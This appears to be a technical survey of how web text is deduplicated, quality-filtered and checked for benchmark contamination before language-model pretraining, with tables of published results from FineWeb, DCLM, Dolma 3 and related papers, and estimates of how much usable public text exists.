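Nobody can compute s for every pair of pages in a web corpus, because 12.8 billion documents make about 80 billion billion pairs. MinHash estimates s from a short signature of each page. It hashes every run on a page and keeps only the smallest value. Since hash values are effectively random, every run in the two pages combined is equally likely to have the smallest value. The two pages get the same minimum only if they share that run, which happens with probability s. Penedo and colleagues repeat this with 112 hash functions, so each page gets a signature of 112 numbers, and two pages agree on any one of them with probability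 s.

They divide the signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers, and count two pages as duplicates if they agree on all 8 numbers in at least one bucket. A program can find such pairs by sorting the buckets, without comparing every page with every other. The probability of a match follows step by step:

- The pages agree on all 8 numbers in a given bucket with probability s^8.
- They differ somewhere in that bucket with probability 1 − s^8.
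- They differ somewhere in all 14 buckets with probability (1 − s^8)^14.
- They agree on at least one whole bucket with probability 1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

RefinedWeb used 450 buckets of 20, so its formula is 1 − (1 − s^20)^450.

| Similarity s | Chance of a match, FineWeb (14 × 8) | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb (450 × 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
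| 0.9 | 99.96% | Almost 100% |

Marta's and Jonas's pages would have about a 91% chance of matching under FineWeb's settings. RefinedWeb's settings separate similar pages from dissimilar ones more sharply, but they require 80 times as many hash values. Penedo and colleagues thought computing fewer hash values was worth the extra uncertainty near the threshold.

MinHash takes a lot of time and storage to run on billions of documents. *LSHBloom* (2024) extrapolates from tests on up to 39 million documents that a standard implementation would need 200 days and 277 terabytes to process 5 billion, and proposes storing the buckets in Bloom filters to save space. Better engineering also helps. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers a small Chinese and English model, describes a system that runs MinHash over tens of billions of documents in one pass.

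MinHash finds pairs of matching pages, but builders need groups so that they can keep one page from each. FineWeb forms these groups by transitive clustering. If A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other, and the program keeps one page from the cluster at random. This can group pages that are not copies of each other. If A and B each have a similarity of 0.8 to C, their similarity to each other can be as low as 0.6. A long enough chain of matches can join pages with nothing in common, and the program would still delete all but one of them.

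### Suffix arrays

A deduplication program can use a suffix array to find repeated passages wherever they begin and end. The program joins all the documents into one long string, lists every suffix (the text from a given position to the end), and sorts the list alphabetically. Sorting puts suffixes that start with the same passage next to each other. For "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice. The program finds every repeat in a single scan by comparing each suffix with the next one.

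Li and colleagues removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. On Marta's and Jonas's pages, this would delete everything from "Turn the bike" to the last share button, leaving only the two titles and bylines. Running MinHash first usually avoids this by removing one of the pages. The program they used also has to hold the whole text in one machine's memory, so builders usually split the corpus into shards and search each separately, which misses copies in different shards.

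To compare the methods, Li and colleagues applied them to 76 billion tokens of filtered web text and trained models at the 1B-1x scale:

| Method | Tokens removed | CORE (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.7 |
| Exact hashing | 13% | 26.0 |
| MinHash | 18% | 25.6 |
| Suffix array | 33% | 26.6 |
| Bloom filter | 26% | 26.8 |
| Exact hashing, MinHash and suffix array | 41% | 26.8 |

All the methods help, but the test is too noisy to rank them. For instance, exact hashing followed by MinHash scored 25.0, worse than either alone. At the 7B-2x scale, the Bloom filter came within 0.2 points of MinHash plus suffix arrays on CORE and within 0.1 on MMLU. It also left more text (a projected 3.8 trillion tokens, against 3.2 trillion) and was easier to run on very large corpora, so Li and colleagues used it for DCLM-Baseline.

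None of these methods would match two articles that report the same event in different words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that such pairs matter more as models improve, because a capable model learns the same thing from both. The MobileLLM-R2 pipeline removes such duplicates by turning each document into a vector that represents its meaning and deleting documents whose vectors are nearly identical. Li and colleagues found no benefit from a similar method at the 1B scale (27.1 on CORE, against 27.5 without it). This result is consistent with the paper's argument because their models were small, but it does not confirm it.

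### FineWeb's experiments with snapshots

A page that stays online for years can appear in dozens of Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo and colleagues found that removing all the repeats barely helped, though they had expected it to give the best model. They ran MinHash over all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest and working backwards, and kept text from an older snapshot only if nothing newer matched it. The oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text, and only 4 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens remained. A model trained on 350 billion of these scored little better than one trained on text with all the copies left in, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

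To see what had gone wrong, the FineWeb team examined an older snapshot, 2013-48 (the 48th week of 2013). Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team removed the copies within the deleted text, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on the kept text and another on these 171 billion tokens. The model trained on the deleted text did better. In the samples the team read, the kept text had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. This comparison led to FineWeb's own filter rules.

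The FineWeb team then ran MinHash with the same settings on each snapshot separately, ignoring copies in other snapshots. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb. The team also tried lighter ways to remove copies across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line. Each method deleted between 71.5% and 85% of the remaining tokens and made the model worse.

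Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies. Removing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. A plausible reason is that if a page has one copy in each snapshot, somebody maintained it for years and the crawler kept revisiting it, whereas spam tends to disappear sooner. After the program deletes every old page that also exists in a newer snapshot, the pages left from 2013 are mostly ones that nobody kept online.

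### The number of copies as a sign of quality

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues tested this idea on DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many copies. Li and colleagues had found that running MinHash over the whole dataset would remove 85% of its documents. Fang and colleagues selected 138 billion tokens from it in four ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

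| How they chose the text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Keep one copy of each page, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random, copies included | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each page that has at least 7 | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Random sampling did well because it took less than 4% of the dataset. A page with 20 copies was about 20 times as likely to be sampled as a page with one, but few pages were sampled more than once. The sample therefore contained more of the widely copied pages without much repetition. When Fang and colleagues kept whole groups of copies together, repetition increased and scores fell sharply. So widely copied pages tend to be better, but training on many copies of them still hurts the model. The size of the effect is less certain. With another team's deduplicated version of DCLM-Baseline, the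 gap on MMLU was about 13 points at 7 billion parameters but only 1.5 at 12 billion.

FineWeb's experiment measured the benefit of favouring long-lived pages, but probably little of the harm from repeating them. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of 20 trillion, so a page with 100 copies would appear in it about twice. A model that used all of FineWeb could be trained on the same page 100 times. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that small samples hide most of the repetition.

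Some later builders delete the copies but record how many there were. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes saving how many snapshots and how many websites each document appears in, as one of several quality signals. *FineWeb2* (2025), on a multilingual successor to FineWeb, reports that using such counts to restore some copies helped even in languages where removing duplicates had made little difference.

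### How Dolma 3 removes copies

For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues chose the opposite of FineWeb's approach and removed as much repetition as they could, in three stages.

| Stage | Documents left | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.7 billion | – |
| Exact hashing | 12.8 billion | Identical documents |
| MinHash | 9.8 billion | Near-identical documents |
| Suffix arrays | 9.7 billion | Repeated passages, 14% of the text by bytes |

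They ran exact hashing on each snapshot, then on all the snapshots together. MinHash would also have caught identical documents, but exact hashing takes far less compute. They then ran MinHash with 26 buckets of 11 numbers, targeting a similarity of 0.8. Because MinHash matches can form chains that link dissimilar documents, they computed the true similarity of every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents and ran a much stricter MinHash on larger clusters. They kept the most recently crawled document from each group of confirmed copies.

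In the last stage, they looked for passages of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once. Deleting only these passages would leave short scraps of text between them, so the program also deletes any scrap between two repeated passages if at least 80% of the whole stretch is repeated text. According to the report's main text, at least one copy of each passage stays, but the appendix describes removing every occurrence.

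Only exact hashing covered the whole corpus. Ettinger and colleagues ran MinHash separately on each of 32 shards, so it could not remove near-copies that were in different shards. If documents went to shards at random, about 31 of 100 near-copies of a page would remain.

They knew that this procedure throws away a sign of quality, and cite Fang and colleagues for this. They planned to start with as little repetition as possible and then repeat good documents on purpose, as a later section describes.

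Dolma 3's approach does not conflict with FineWeb's results. Suppose a good page appears in 80 snapshots and a page of advertisements in only one. Removing copies within each snapshot leaves 80 copies of the good page, so a randomly drawn page is 80 times as likely to be the good page as the advertisements. Removing copies across all snapshots leaves one of each, so the two become equally likely. FineWeb's first experiment trained on text deduplicated this way, which is why its model did badly. Dolma 3 also removes copies across all snapshots, but a classifier then scores both pages, so the builders can drop the advertisements and use the good page several times. In effect, the classifier's score replaces the number of copies as the measure of quality. This works only if the scores are good, but it lets builders limit how often a page repeats, which depends on the crawler in FineWeb's approach.

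### Repeated passages inside documents

Removing whole documents leaves a lot of repetition within the ones that remain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it for the technology company Tencent in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. After running MinHash over a whole corpus, they split it into lines and found that lines occurring only once made up 54% of the text. Lines occurring two to four times made up 22%, and those occurring more than 20 times made up 11%. The most frequent lines were mainly menus, copyright notices and advertisements. Lines with few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations, which may be worth keeping.

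Their method counts how often each passage occurs in the whole corpus and then decides how many copies to keep. The rule imitates what happens when a program searches N random shards separately and deletes every passage that occurs twice or more in the same shard. A given copy survives if none of the other C − 1 copies lands in its shard, so the expected number of survivors is:

g = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

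A passage with few copies usually keeps most of them, and one with hundreds loses nearly all. Wang and colleagues keep this curve but do away with the shards. N becomes a setting, 33.3 in their experiments, and they add an adjustment for the length L of the passage in characters:

T = 1 + (g − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up

The program keeps T copies of a repeated passage, and T is always one for passages of 512 characters or more. For a 100-character sentence, it keeps all 3 copies if the sentence occurs 3 times, 11 if it occurs 33 times, and one if it occurs 200 times. To avoid leaving many small gaps in documents, the program deletes surplus text only in stretches of at least 100 characters.

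They tested the method on FineWeb-Edu, training each model on 295 billion tokens and averaging eight benchmarks.

| Treatment | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays in shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of every passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 905 billion | 52.90 |

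MinHash over the whole corpus lowered the score slightly, which is consistent with FineWeb's results. The new rule scored 0.76 points higher than keeping one copy of everything, which is some evidence that a few copies are worth keeping. It scored only 0.11 points higher than suffix arrays, a difference too small to mean much. On a separate corpus of web pages containing code, the rule removed about 11% of the tokens and raised the average score from 37.98 to 41.40, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with other methods there.

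## Classifiers that pick the best documents

A page can pass every rule and have no duplicates but still be of little use for training. Most builders therefore score the remaining documents with a quality classifier, a small trained model, and now keep only the best. Li and colleagues consider this the key step in building DCLM-Baseline. A classifier learns from examples its builders labelled good or bad, so the choice of examples determines which pages score well.

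### How a fastText classifier scores a page

DCLM uses fastText, the tool that also identifies languages. The program breaks a page into features, which in DCLM's version are single words and pairs of neighbouring words. "Take off the wheel" has four words and three pairs. During training, each feature acquires a vector, which is a list of numbers. To score a page, the program averages the vectors of all its features into one vector h and computes:

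p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here w is another learned vector, and w·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The score p, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the page belongs with the good examples.

Since h is an average, w·h is the average of fixed weights, one for each feature on the page. If a page has only three features, with weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.8, the average is 0.4 and p is 0.60. If the weights averaged −1, p would be 0.27. Word order matters only within pairs, so the classifier can't check whether an argument makes sense or a fact is true. It measures how closely a page's vocabulary matches that of the good examples. Using pairs as well as single words raised DCLM's CORE score from 40.0 to 41.0.

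Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half bad. The bad examples were random web pages that had already passed the heuristic filters, so the classifier learned to tell good pages from ordinary ones. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions with responses. The other half were questions from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each with its highest-scoring answer.

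They compared this classifier with other ways of choosing documents, at the 1B-1x scale:

| Method | What it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | Everything that passed the heuristic filters and deduplication | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages from well-linked sites | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | One page from each group with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on BGE vectors | Pages that a linear model scores highly, using vectors from a pre-trained text model | 27.2 |
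| AskLLM | Pages that a chat model rates as suitable for training | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages whose words the same small model ranks among a few likely choices | 29.2 |
| fastText | Pages that resemble OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 30.2 |

FastText scored well above using no classifier, but only one point above the next method. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently study how much scores vary between runs, so the order of the top few methods is uncertain. Still, asking a chat model about every page gave no better result than counting words and word pairs, though it takes far more compute.

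### The choice of examples and the cut-off

GPT-3's developers used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as their good examples. Li and colleagues tried similar sources at the 7B-1x scale and kept the top 10% of documents, except where the table gives a different share.

| Good examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
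| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5, top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5, top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

All three conventional choices gave a lower CORE score than using no classifier. Picking pages that look like an encyclopedia therefore made the model worse on most of these tasks, although Wikipedia helped on MMLU. The cut-off matters nearly as much as the examples. When the classifier kept a fifth of the documents, it barely improved CORE but lowered MMLU.

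The gain also depends on how the model is trained. With a higher learning rate and lower weight decay (two settings that control how training adjusts the parameters), the classifier raised MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3, compared with a rise from 25.4 to 29.2 in the table. A test with poor settings can therefore hide most of a filter's benefit.

For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of documents, which left 3.2 billion. This suits builders who have more text than they can train on. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that filters, including DCLM's, lose their advantage when the computing budget is very large (discussed in a later section).

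### FineWeb-Edu

Penedo and colleagues labelled their examples by having Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rate the educational value of 460,000 random pages from one FineWeb snapshot on a scale of 0 to 5. The model added up each score step by step from a list of criteria. They instructed it to focus on knowledge at primary and middle school level, because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

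Running Llama 3 on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the FineWeb team trained a small model to imitate its ratings. An existing model with 110 million parameters turns each page into a vector, and a linear regression turns the vector into a score. The team trained the regression on 410,000 of the pages Llama 3 had rated and checked it on the other 50,000. Scoring all of FineWeb with this model took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $12,000 at $2 an hour.

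FineWeb-Edu keeps the FineWeb pages that a small model scored 3 or more after rounding. On 50,000 test pages, the small model's decisions matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%, a measure that combines the share of good pages it found with the share of its picks that were good. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb. For models with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

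The filter also changed the mix of topics. Penedo and colleagues grouped pages from both datasets by subject and compared the group sizes.

- Education, learning and teaching gained share, as did history, culture and politics.
- Business, finance and law lost share, as did entertainment, film and theatre, and places, travel and real estate.

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. The one trained on FineWeb was better at predicting general web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. It was also better at predicting forums such as 4chan, whose text many builders would prefer to exclude. FineWeb-Edu is therefore a better source of schoolbook knowledge but less representative of how people write online.

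FineWeb-Edu did worse than DCLM-Baseline in tests by Li and colleagues, who built DCLM-Baseline. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 280 billion tokens from each dataset. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 41.9 on CORE and 37.3 on MMLU, while the DCLM-Baseline model scored 48.9 and 50.8. However, the two datasets differ in more than their classifiers.

### Choosing the examples by experiment

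DCLM's builders picked their good examples by hand, and FineWeb-Edu's builders used Llama's ratings. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested candidate examples before using them. Training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 hours, which is too long to repeat for every candidate. The team instead took a model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 10 billion, with the candidate text making up 30% of the mixture. Each test took about 110 H100 hours. If the model improved more than it did on the usual mixture, they kept the text as good examples.

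Wang and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on 600,000 good and bad documents, used it to relabel some of the text, and trained it again. A third round of training did not help. The good examples included textbooks, synthetic lessons, OpenHermes 2.5, ELI5, pages from selected websites, and pages that a language model rated highly. The bad examples came from five English corpora and several Chinese ones. The finished classifier can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs. It selected about 1 trillion English tokens from FineWeb.

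They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens from each dataset. The last column shows results for the dataset that kept only pages accepted by all of several classifiers.

| Test | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ultra-FineWeb | Several classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| ARC, harder questions | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| ARC, easier questions | 59.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
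| OpenBookQA | 22.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| CommonSenseQA | 34.3 | 31.5 | 36.5 | 36.9 |
| HellaSwag | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 41.4 |
| PIQA | 73.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| SIQA | 39.0 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 39.4 |
| Winogrande | 55.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| Average | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 46.3 |

The first four tests consist of school or exam questions, and the other five measure common sense. FineWeb-Edu's whole advantage over FineWeb comes from the exam questions. It scored slightly lower on all five common-sense tests, although some of those gaps are small enough to be chance. Ultra-FineWeb avoids most of this loss, perhaps because its examples are more varied. Requiring several classifiers to agree produced the best average but the lowest scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande. Whether a stricter filter looks better therefore depends partly on how many exam-like tests the average includes.

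### What the scores measure

If classifiers found good writing, people's opinions of a page should help predict how useful it is for training. Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge 499 pages as good or bad for training a language model. Three people judged each page, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time. Li and colleagues then used ROC-AUC to measure how well each filter matched the majority verdict. ROC-AUC is the chance that a filter scores a random good page above a random bad one.

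AskLLM agreed with the human judges most often, about 82% of the time, but the model trained on its selection reached only about 28.5 on CORE. The best and worst fastText filters both matched the judges about 73% of the time, although the best led to much better models. The judges had a list of the evaluation tasks and instructions to consider them. This small sample gives no sign that hiring people to rate pages would produce a better training set. Li and colleagues suggest that human curators might choose text with too little variety.

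Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested whether classifiers select text like their good examples. They trained classifiers on several sets of good examples, including instruction data and mathematical web pages, used each classifier to filter RedPajama v2, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. With most sets, stricter filtering improved scores on the easier ARC questions. But as the filter tightened, the models first got better and then worse at predicting the good examples themselves. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

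The explanation lies in what a classifier computes. For any kind of page, let r be its share of the good examples divided by its share of the web. An ideal classifier gives that kind of page this score:

s = r / (1 + r)

Suppose news reports make up 20% of the good examples and 20% of the web, while worked science problems make up 5% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The ratio of these shares, r, is 1 for news reports and 50 for science problems, which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.98. A strict filter keeps the science problems and drops the news, even though news was four times as common among the good examples. A page's score depends on how rare pages like it are on the web as well as how common they are among the good examples.

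Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one set of good examples into tenths by classifier score. Models trained on more tightly filtered data predicted the top tenth steadily better and the bottom tenth much worse. The top tenth was also closest in meaning to the ARC questions. In another experiment, they used a classifier to select a large "high-quality" set from the web, enough to train on without repetition. A model trained directly on that set scored 50.1% on the easier ARC questions. When they instead used the set as good examples for a second classifier and trained a model on the 1% of text that classifier scored highest, the model scored 53.8%. They conclude that filtering works mostly by removing bad text, and that a small set of good documents is more useful for training a classifier than for training the model.

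They also propose a stricter definition of quality, under which text A is better than text B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B does. Corpora with fewer scrambled pages mostly passed this test against corpora with more. Text that a classifier had scored highly did not consistently pass it against lower-scoring text, so the classifier does not rank text by quality in this sense.

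Style affects the scores too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Two Nvidia classifiers were more sensitive to the change on average. The scores therefore depend on more than what a page teaches, and someone who wanted to plant text in a training set could exploit this.

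Part of the problem may come from the language model that labelled the examples. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

### Do classifiers select text that looks like the tests?

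The evidence suggests that these classifiers favor documents that resemble benchmark questions, to some extent. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, the best examples for improving ARC scores were ARC questions. *DataComp-LM* used questions with short, clear answers, which is also the form of most benchmarks. BETR, a method described in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), openly selects for this resemblance. It measures the similarity between a sample of web pages and more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to find more pages like the closest matches.

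A model trained on more biology text may do better on a biology exam because it has learned more biology, which isn't cheating. But people who want a model for contracts, travel or fiction might need one trained on the text that the classifier removes.

A more serious possibility is that classifiers favor copies of the test questions. In *Gaperon*, a paper on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 35 benchmark questions and their solutions into 99,965 pages from FineWeb and scored everything with four classifiers. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in its top 5%. If a builder kept only the top 5% of a corpus, any such question that had leaked onto the web would become about 20 times as common in the training text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also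 ranked the questions high, though less consistently.

Godey and colleagues found such a leak in DCLM, which contains a website with many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, along with their answers and explanations. They also searched the training data of two generations of Ai2's models for the exact wording of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's, which included DCLM. These are rough estimates, because some questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", can also appear in unrelated text.

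Whether leaks raise scores much is less clear. Ai2's second-generation model with 7 billion parameters scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. But Mistral's model also scored 5.4 points higher on them, one of Meta's scored 8.4 points higher, and one of Godey and colleagues' own scored 6.2 points higher. Questions that appear on many websites may be easier, or all these models may have seen them. Godey and colleagues also deliberately added test questions to the data late in training. Even when these made up 75% of the mixture, their models only moderately outperformed other open models.

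Li and colleagues tested the effect on DCLM-Baseline directly. They searched for pages containing a question from MMLU or HellaSwag and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text, and then trained another 7-billion-parameter model at the 7B-2x scale.

| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 51.8 | 77.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline without the matches | 52.7 | 78.4 |

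The scores did not fall, so the model's results on these two tests probably don't come from word-for-word copies. The small rises are presumably chance. The check could still miss reworded questions, and it deleted only the question and its options, so an explanation of the answer could remain. For their other tests, Li and colleagues compared scores with and without the questions that overlapped heavily with the training text, and found little difference.

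The search flagged 0.007% of documents in DCLM-Baseline, 0.009% in FineWeb-Edu and 0.001% in a later version of Dolma. The first two rates are seven and nine times the third, although Li and colleagues call all three roughly similar. The experiment with hidden questions would predict a difference in this direction. DCLM-Baseline has 3.2 billion documents, so its rate amounts to about 220,000 flagged documents, many of them false alarms.

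Searching for copies cannot show whether the classifier favours pages that read like an exam. Deleting the copies left DCLM-Baseline with its large share of clear questions and direct answers. Testing whether the classifier favours such pages would require evaluating models on something unlike the benchmarks, such as how well they write ordinary prose.

Godey and colleagues had a language model label 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality according to accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, then trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier did not rank the hidden test questions especially high. A language model generally rated passages written by models trained mostly on text the classifier favored above passages from rival models. But these models did poorly on benchmarks. The smallest scored 51.8 on HellaSwag, compared with 68.3 for an Ai2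 model of about the same size.

The classifier may not be the cause of that gap. In a smaller test that varied only the data, training on the top 10% of pages by the classifier's score gave about the same benchmark results as training on FineWeb-Edu. Godey and colleagues list other possible causes, including how they packed documents together and how they changed the mixture of sources during training. They also chose not to remove benchmark questions from their data, partly because the training data of the models they would be compared with had not been thoroughly cleaned either.

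## How much text is left, and when looser filters win

Strict filtering leaves much less text than the largest models need. DCLM's pool holds 240 trillion tokens, and DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that Li and colleagues made from it, holds 3.8 trillion. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 190 billion parameters, which takes about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest recent runs used around 5 × 10^26. Under the same rule, a run that size would train a model of 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens, more than ten times what DCLM-Baseline contains.

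Developers can run short of text even for small models, because they now overtrain them. Mohri and colleagues use 600 tokens per parameter as a current ratio, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, one pass over DCLM-Baseline is enough for a model of only 6 billion parameters. A developer who needs more can repeat the good text or include worse text. Later sections cover text from outside the web and text written by models.

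### How much public text exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates the size of the public web from Google's index, which it puts at about 250 billion pages. With an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

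Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting model performance much, and that training on it repeatedly could increase the effective amount three- to fivefold. *Will we run out of data?*, the research institute Epoch AI's own summary of the work, gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That total counts repeated passes, so it implies only 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens.

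The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median forecast is that a single training run will use the whole stock of text in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining would bring the date forward by about a year.

The trend also implies a dataset of nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026. Companies with the largest training runs don't publish their dataset sizes, so outsiders can't check this. Published sizes have grown much less. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 13.7 trillion distinct tokens for a large open-weight model.

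The report on Beam also gives a recent measure of supply. Reflection AI gathered 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial crawls, removed exact copies, and set aside most non-English text. The remaining text shrank as follows:

| Stage | Trillions of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Start | 111.0 |
| Near-copies removed | 52.7 |
| Heuristic rules applied | 19.5 |
| Quality classifiers applied | 9.7 |

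The final figure is 18% of the deduplicated text, within the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. It is also two and a half times the size of DCLM-Baseline, so the amount of usable text depends heavily on how strictly the builder filters.

New web pages add little text. If every snapshot in a year had 0.7 billion new addresses, as August 2026's did, and pages averaged 1,200 tokens, as in the DCLM pool, the year would add about 10 trillion raw tokens, or 4% of the pool. DCLM's filters would keep perhaps 0.16 trillion of those. More generally, the 2025 paper *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* notes that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

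### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to runs of more than one epoch, meaning more than one full pass over the data. Formulas of this kind replace the number of training tokens D with an effective number:

D_eff = U + η × (D − U)

U is the number of distinct tokens, and η is the average value of a repeated token compared with a fresh one. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up to about four epochs, after which returns diminished.

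Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured η directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated web text and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. For example, if five epochs over 1 trillion tokens give the same loss as one epoch over 3 trillion, the 4 trillion repeated tokens are equivalent to 2 trillion fresh ones, so η is 0.5.

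In a second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The number of epochs R at which η fell to a half depended on the number of training tokens per parameter:

R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The measured values were four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten epochs at 300. If this held for much larger models, five epochs over DCLM-Baseline would be equivalent to about 11 trillion fresh tokens. That would help a lot, but the largest runs would still need more tokens.

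With a fixed amount of text, more compute eventually stops helping. For 1 billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves give the lowest loss at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Beyond that point, both a larger model and more epochs raise the loss. In separate runs on 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell as models grew, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

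### Repeating good text or admitting worse text

Fang and colleagues compared the two remedies using the same total number of training tokens. They trained some models on DCLM-Baseline for up to ten epochs, and others for one epoch on the RefinedWeb-style text from which DCLM-Baseline takes the top 10% of documents. The table gives CORE scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, so a ten-epoch run uses only 25 billion distinct tokens.

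| Epochs | Default weight decay | Best weight decay tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

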